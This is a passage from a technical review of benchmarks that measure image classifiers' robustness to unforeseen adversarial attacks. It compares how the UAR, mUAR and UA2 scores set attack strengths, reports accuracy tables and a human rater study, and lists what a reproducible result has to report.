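|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 300 | 86.1% | 50.3 | 33.6 |
| 2 and 600 | 85.1% | 62.8 | 41.0 |
| 4 and 1,200 | 81.3% | 72.9 | 46.9 |
| 8 and 2,400 | 76.5% | 80.0 | 50.8 |
| 16 and 4,800 | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Accuracy on unaltered images falls by almost 18 points here, but mUAR doesn't decline. So lower clean accuracy doesn't by itself lower mUAR, and the kind of distortion used in training must also matter.

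L2 training alone reached an mUAR of 50.7. Adding L-infinity attacks raised this by 0.2 points and doubled the computation. Kang, Sun and colleagues recommend L2 training as a baseline, though it leaves much room for improvement. Networks trained against a single attack reach a UAR above 80 on that attack, and often above 90.

### What the match depends on

Attacks calibrated to be about equally hard for adversarially trained networks can still differ in how visible they are. L-infinity at ε = 8 and Gabor at ε = 400 leave almost the same accuracy, though the Gabor noise is probably much easier to see.

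The match also holds only for one architecture and training recipe, because all the ImageNet-100 values come from ResNet-50 networks trained for 90 passes through the data. A network with more capacity might improve more against one attack than another. In the joint training against L-infinity and elastic attacks described earlier, a ResNet-101 scored only two points higher on each attack than one of the two ResNet-50 runs. Those two runs differed from each other by much more, so the random seed mattered more than network size there.

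The main practical obstacle to recalibrating is the compute it takes. If Kang, Sun and colleagues trained a network at every doubling of epsilon between the listed extremes, ImageNet-100 required six networks for JPEG, seven for elastic and nine for Gabor. At 192 GPU-hours or more each, training them took at least 4,224 GPU-hours, or 22 days on a machine with eight GPUs. With the finished table, a new model needs only six evaluations per attack, about 6 GPU-hours in total, and no training. This difference gives researchers a reason to keep using the table after the reference networks have become outdated.

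They may be outdated by now. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) compares plain adversarial training with training that adds a regularisation term. A network trained against JPEG had 80.9% accuracy against that attack without the term and 81.7% with it. For elastic, accuracy rose from 78.6% to 80.2%. Gains this small wouldn't change a UAR much, and random variation between runs could account for some of them. The term helped far more against an unfamiliar attack, raising the elastic-trained network's accuracy against JPEG from 5.7% to 50.8%.

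Extra training data is a more serious problem for the 2019 reference. The reference networks trained only on the 100 classes, and their accuracy under the four attacks in the table is at most 85.9%, even at the weakest settings. The ordinary ResNet-50 in the middle version trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and classified 94.2% of the unaltered ImageNet-100 pictures correctly. A defence that starts from such a network could exceed the ATA at weak strengths partly because it trained on more photographs, and its UAR would then overstate its robustness to the attack.

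A better reference would lower every existing score, even if the models stayed the same. If the ATA for elastic rose by 10 points at all six strengths, the ordinary ResNet-50's UAR on elastic would drop from 24.9 to 21.7. Its rank on elastic would stay the same, but ranks by mUAR could change because elastic would count for less in the average. UAR scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers used the same ATA table and the same six strengths.

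## Fixed epsilon levels, human checks and later use

For the 2023 benchmark, Kaufmann and colleagues replaced the six calibrated sizes with three fixed distortion levels for each attack (low, medium and high). Evaluators can use these levels without training reference networks. But the levels aren't matched across attacks, so medium JPEG may be much easier or harder to resist than medium Gabor.

### The three levels

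| Attack | Norm | ImageNet: low, medium, high | CIFAR-10: low, medium, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | L-infinity | 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 | 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 |
| JPEG | L-infinity | 1/255, 3/255, 6/255 | 1/255, 3/255, 6/255 |
| Elastic | L2 | 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 |
| Gabor | L-infinity | 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 | 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 |

These ranges are much narrower than the 2019 ones. On ImageNet, ε grows sixfold from low to high for JPEG, fivefold for elastic and threefold for Gabor. The calibrated 2019 sizes for ImageNet-100 grew 32-fold, 64-fold and 256-fold, respectively.

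Kaufmann and colleagues give no rule for choosing these values of ε.

### UA2 and what a single level leaves out

Unforeseen Adversarial Accuracy (UA2) is a network's mean accuracy over eight attacks, each at one level:

$$\mathrm{UA2}(f)=\frac{1}{8}\sum_{A}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_A,f)$$

Here Acc is the accuracy of network f under attack A at strength ε_A. The eight attacks are JPEG, elastic, Gabor, snow, wood (concentric rings), glitch (shifted colour channels in horizontal bars), kaleidoscope (coloured polygons) and pixel (blocks of averaged colour). Kaufmann and colleagues chose them for their variety and because they work on networks of different sizes. Developers are not allowed to train a defence on these eight, but they may tune it on the other eleven attacks in the collection. Each level has its own score, and "UA2" on its own means the score at the medium level.

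UA2 is easier to interpret than UAR because it is a plain accuracy. A UA2 of 20 means the network classifies 20% of the attacked images correctly, averaged over the attacks. But UA2 doesn't correct for differences in difficulty between attacks. Across the ten networks in the next table, average accuracy at the medium level ranges from 9.0% against the pixel attack to 28.0% against the wood attack.

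A single level also doesn't show how quickly accuracy falls as ε grows. The L2-trained network described earlier resisted small elastic displacements but failed against large ones, so it could look strong or weak depending on the level. DINOv2's accuracy barely changed as ε quadrupled, which was a sign that PGD had failed, and testing at one level would not have shown this.

### Ten networks at the medium level

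The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last four networks had adversarial training, at the strength in brackets.

| Network | Unaltered images | L-infinity, 4/255 | JPEG | Elastic | Gabor | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-large | 86.1 | 15.3 | 14.3 | 42.6 | 29.9 | 27.7 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | 87.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 39.1 | 23.1 | 19.2 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-huge | 86.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 42.5 | 22.2 | 17.7 |
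| Swin-base | 85.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 31.4 | 32.0 | 15.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.4 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| ResNet-50 with CutMix | 78.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 17.9 | 2.7 | 6.1 |
| ConvNeXt-base, L-infinity (4/255) | 76.1 | 58.0 | 39.0 | 23.8 | 12.8 | 22.3 |
| ViT-base, L-infinity (4/255) | 76.8 | 57.1 | 52.6 | 26.3 | 19.5 | 25.8 |
| ResNet-50, L-infinity (8/255) | 54.5 | 38.9 | 6.9 | 11.8 | 1.2 | 10.0 |
| ResNet-50, L2 (5) | 56.1 | 34.1 | 39.7 | 11.9 | 2.5 | 13.9 |

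Large modern networks without adversarial training have no measured resistance to JPEG attacks, except for DINOv2, whose score is doubtful. They resist elastic and Gabor attacks better than any adversarially trained network here. ConvNeXt-V2-large, for example, scores 0.0% on JPEG, 39.1% on elastic and 23.1% on Gabor.

Kaufmann and colleagues recommend L2 training as a baseline because the L2-trained ResNet-50 has a higher UA2 than the L-infinity-trained one, 13.9% against 10.0%. All of that lead comes from JPEG, where the gap is 32.8 points. The averages over the other seven attacks are 10.2% for L2 training and 10.4% for L-infinity training. The lead would have shrunk with a much smaller JPEG ε, because both networks would have kept most of their accuracy, or with a much larger one, because both would have lost it.

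The middle version, in which L2 training also scored higher, better supports the recommendation. Its mUAR scores average six strengths of each attack, so they depend less on any one ε, although JPEG is again one of the attacks.

### Why JPEG resembles a norm attack

Across the ten networks, accuracy against JPEG correlates with accuracy against the L-infinity attack at 0.89, compared with −0.24 for elastic and −0.20 for Gabor. Ten hand-picked networks are a small sample, but the difference is large.

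Kaufmann and colleagues don't explain why the JPEG attack resembles the L-infinity attack, but the reason may be how the two are constructed. Adding a given amount to a JPEG coefficient adds the same wave pattern to the pixels of any picture, apart from rounding and clipping. The attacker can also adjust tens of thousands of coefficients, each with a small effect. The L-infinity attack works the same way, except that each adjustment changes a single pixel value. By contrast, the effect of an elastic displacement depends on the neighbouring pixels, and a Gabor attacker has relatively few weights to adjust.

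However, a high correlation doesn't prove that two attacks work alike. The Snow attack has an even higher correlation, 0.97, although it draws snowflakes over the picture.

The geometry may also explain why L2 training helped the ResNet-50 so much against JPEG. The DCT preserves L2 length, so a limit on the length of the pixel change protects equally against fine and coarse patterns. If the encoded values are plain coefficients of pixels on the 0 to 1 scale, one of the earlier readings, the medium level would allow brightness changes with an L2 length of up to about 4.6, just inside the training limit of 5. An attack at that level could also change the brightness of a single pixel by about 21 grey levels, far more than the 8 allowed in L-infinity training. Colour changes would add to the L2 length, and the unit is uncertain, so this is only a plausible explanation.

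L-infinity training can also work well against JPEG attacks. ViT-base and ConvNeXt-base, trained at only 4/255, score 52.6% and 39.0%, while the ResNet-50 trained at 8/255 scores 6.9%. The ResNet-50's low score therefore reflects the network as much as the kind of training.

### The rater study

Kaufmann and colleagues asked people to label attacked ImageNet images to check that the medium attacks leave the content intact. Raters chose the object from a list of classes or marked the image as too corrupted. They were told that one of the labels was correct and asked to avoid the "corrupted" answer unless necessary. Four raters labelled each image, and the majority answer counted. The paper gives the number of classes as 200 in one place and 100 in another.

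| Images | Correct | Corrupted or ambiguous | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95.4% | 4.2% | 0.4% |
| JPEG | 93.4% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Gabor | 93.4% | 4.0% | 2.6% |
| Elastic | 92.0% | 2.0% | 6.0% |
| Glitch | 80.2% | 16.0% | 3.8% |

The last column is the remainder after the other two, presumably images that the majority labelled wrongly. Oddly, raters marked unaltered images as corrupted or ambiguous seven times as often as JPEG images. The published average over the eight attacks is 91.2% correct, but the individual scores average 90.8%.

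Kaufmann and colleagues don't give the number of images. Every percentage for the individual conditions is a multiple of 0.2, which suggests 500 images per condition. If so, the margin of error is about two points, and the differences between JPEG, Gabor and elastic could be due to chance.

In the study, people could still recognise the object in over 90% of the images from these three attacks, so the object's disappearance can't explain why a network fails on nearly all of them. The comparison with networks is loose, though, because people chose from at most 200 classes and the networks from 1,000.

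Attacks with the same human accuracy can differ in strength against models. Raters were correct on 93.4% of both the JPEG and the Gabor images, but the L2-trained ResNet-50 was correct on 39.7% of the JPEG images and 2.5% of the Gabor images. ConvNeXt-V2-large had the opposite weakness, with 0.0% on JPEG and 23.1% on Gabor. We also can't tell from human accuracy this close to its level on unaltered images how much larger each ε could be before people began to fail. Some attacks may be closer to that point than others, and Glitch is evidently much closer than the other three.

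The study covers only the medium level on ImageNet, not the high level or CIFAR-10, where an elastic distortion affects a much smaller picture. The result may also depend on which network was attacked, because attacks on stronger networks produce more visible distortion. Kaufmann and colleagues don't name the network they used to make the raters' images.

### How later papers set epsilon

#### Theory and CIFAR-10 ranges

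*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) cites the attacks from before the 2023 version and formally defines an unforeseen attacker as one that can produce every image the training attack could, plus others. An elastic attacker at ε = 0.5 is therefore unforeseen for a network trained against elastic attacks at ε = 0.25. But an elastic attack alone isn't unforeseen for an L-infinity-trained network, because each attack can produce images that the other can't. An attacker free to use either method would fit the definition. In everyday use, "unforeseen" covers any attack left out of training.

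Kaufmann and colleagues' defence, variation regularisation, penalises a network when two altered versions of the same image produce very different internal features. In their test at the medium level on 100 ImageNet classes, adding it to training with an LPIPS limit raised UA2 from 26.2% to 29.5%.

For *MultiRobustBench*, Dai and colleagues also used the older attacks, on CIFAR-10. Their 20 strengths for each attack cover these ranges:

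| Attack | Upper end of the range | Step | Part of the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic | 1 | 0.05 | Yes |
| JPEG, L-infinity form | 0.2 | 0.01 | Yes |
| JPEG, L1 form | 20 | 1 | Yes |
| Gabor | 10 | 0.5 | No |

They left Gabor out of the ranking because they considered only the elastic and JPEG attacks suited to CIFAR-10. They show sample pictures at every strength, but where they list the ranges, they don't explain why they end them at these values. If the elastic interval is printed correctly, it includes 0 and excludes 1, so the 20 strengths would run from 0 to 0.95 and the first would be no attack.

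Dai and colleagues offer a common scale for attack strength, which the 2023 levels lack. They measure strength by the error rate of a ResNet-18 trained against the attack. This method is close to the 2019 calibration and likewise depends on the reference networks.

Their objection to mUAR, described earlier, also applies to plain averages of accuracy such as UA2, because these can hide near-total failures too. In their benchmark, the best average score is 67.76 out of 100, while the best score for performance on each model's worst attack is 3.30.

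#### Continual training in 2025

*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* studies how to update a network as new attacks appear. It uses the eight core attacks from 2023 at the medium level, and also at the high level in some tests of adapting to a stronger form of an attack the network was already trained against. Its description of the setup cites Kaufmann and colleagues for these epsilon values and does not justify them separately.

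That reference isn't quite enough to determine the epsilon values. The experiments use CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, but the 2023 tables cover only ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Six of the core attacks have the same medium epsilon in both tables. For Gabor, medium is 0.04 on ImageNet and 0.03 on CIFAR-10, and for snow it is 15 on ImageNet and 4 on CIFAR-10. A reader would have to guess which values apply to CIFAR-100 or check the code.

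A second reference is more misleading because the paper credits Xiao and co-authors with the bound of 0.05 it uses for their 2018 spatial attack. Their attack doesn't bound displacement, and uses 0.05 as the weight of its smoothness penalty. The bound must have come from a later implementation, or someone mistook the weight for a limit.

The paper's CIFAR-10 scores show how far results at the medium level depend on the dataset and training. These are the scores of two networks trained without the paper's regularisation:

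| Attack | Trained against L2 at 0.5 | Trained against L-infinity at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 64.2% | 54.0% |
| Elastic | 45.1% | 51.0% |
| Gabor | 66.9% | 68.9% |
| Mean over the eight core attacks | 49.6% | 51.4% |

L2 training again does better against JPEG, but here L-infinity training has the higher mean, the reverse of the ImageNet ResNet-50 result. The choice of training ε may explain this difference. Kaufmann and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against L2 attacks at ε = 1, and it scored 45.8%, compared with 41.5% for an L-infinity-trained network.

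The paper also reports union accuracy, which counts an image only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack. Over twelve attacks, the L2-trained network averages 44.3% accuracy, but its union accuracy is 0.1%. Almost every image is therefore misclassified under at least one attack, which an average such as UA2 can't show.

#### Latent adversarial training

In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) used the 2023 attacks to test a training method that perturbs the network's internal activations instead of the input image. These activations are unrelated to the latent variables of the JPEG, elastic and Gabor attacks.

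They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet data with planted backdoors, then fine-tuned it on clean data for one epoch with each method and tested it on 18 of the 2023 attacks. Different amounts of training gave different trade-offs between accuracy on unaltered and on attacked images. Their method improved the area under the curve of the best trade-offs by 68% over ordinary adversarial training. Ordinary adversarial training made most networks less robust to the 18 attacks.

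That last result seems to contradict the gains Kaufmann and colleagues found from L2 and L-infinity training. Casper and colleagues see no conflict, because some of their runs improved robustness. The short fine-tuning and the planted backdoors also make the two experiments hard to compare. The main comparison by Casper and colleagues pools the 18 attacks, so it doesn't show how much JPEG, elastic or Gabor contributed. The 2023 paper describes 19 attacks besides the L-infinity one, so the count of 18 is unclear without a list of names.

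### What a reproducible result must state

The first thing to identify is the version, which is often unclear from a citation. *MultiRobustBench* cites "Kang et al., 2019" for the older attacks, and the 2025 paper cites "Kaufmann et al., 2019" for the 2023 ones. Both citations give 2019 because they refer to the same preprint. The benchmark's name doesn't identify the version either. Kang, Sun and colleagues already call their framework ImageNet-UA in the middle version, which has different attacks and a different score, and the 2025 paper also calls the 2023 attacks "the UAR benchmark". The code is a better guide, because the older attacks are in *advex-uar* and the 2023 ones are in *adversarial-corruptions*. A commit identifier specifies the exact files.

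The table lists what else a reader needs, using the 2023 elastic attack on ImageNet as an example.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Attack and norm | Elastic, L2 bound on the latent variables |
| Epsilon | 0.25, with the unit from the source file |
| Images | 224 by 224 pixels, values from 0 to 1, and how many images |
| Fixed parts of the attack | Size and width of the smoothing kernel, treatment of borders |
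| Search | 100 steps of 0.003, random start, loss, number of restarts |
| Network | Exact weights, training attacks and their ε, accuracy on unaltered images |

The label "medium" can't replace the value of ε because its meaning changes with the dataset. The attack's fixed settings also matter because changing them changes the attack, even if ε stays the same. For JPEG, these settings are the quantisation table, the colour averaging and the treatment of rounding. For Gabor, they are the kernel settings, the number of points, the normalisation and the line of code where ε is applied.

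Authors should report the accuracy for each attack as well as the average, at several values of ε if the computing budget allows. If Kaufmann and colleagues had published only the average, UA2, readers could not have seen that JPEG accounts for the L2-trained ResNet-50's lead. Authors should also explain why they chose each ε. They might choose the largest value at which raters still named the object, or the value at which trained networks keep 60% accuracy. Both choices are defensible, but they can lead to very different settings for the same attack.
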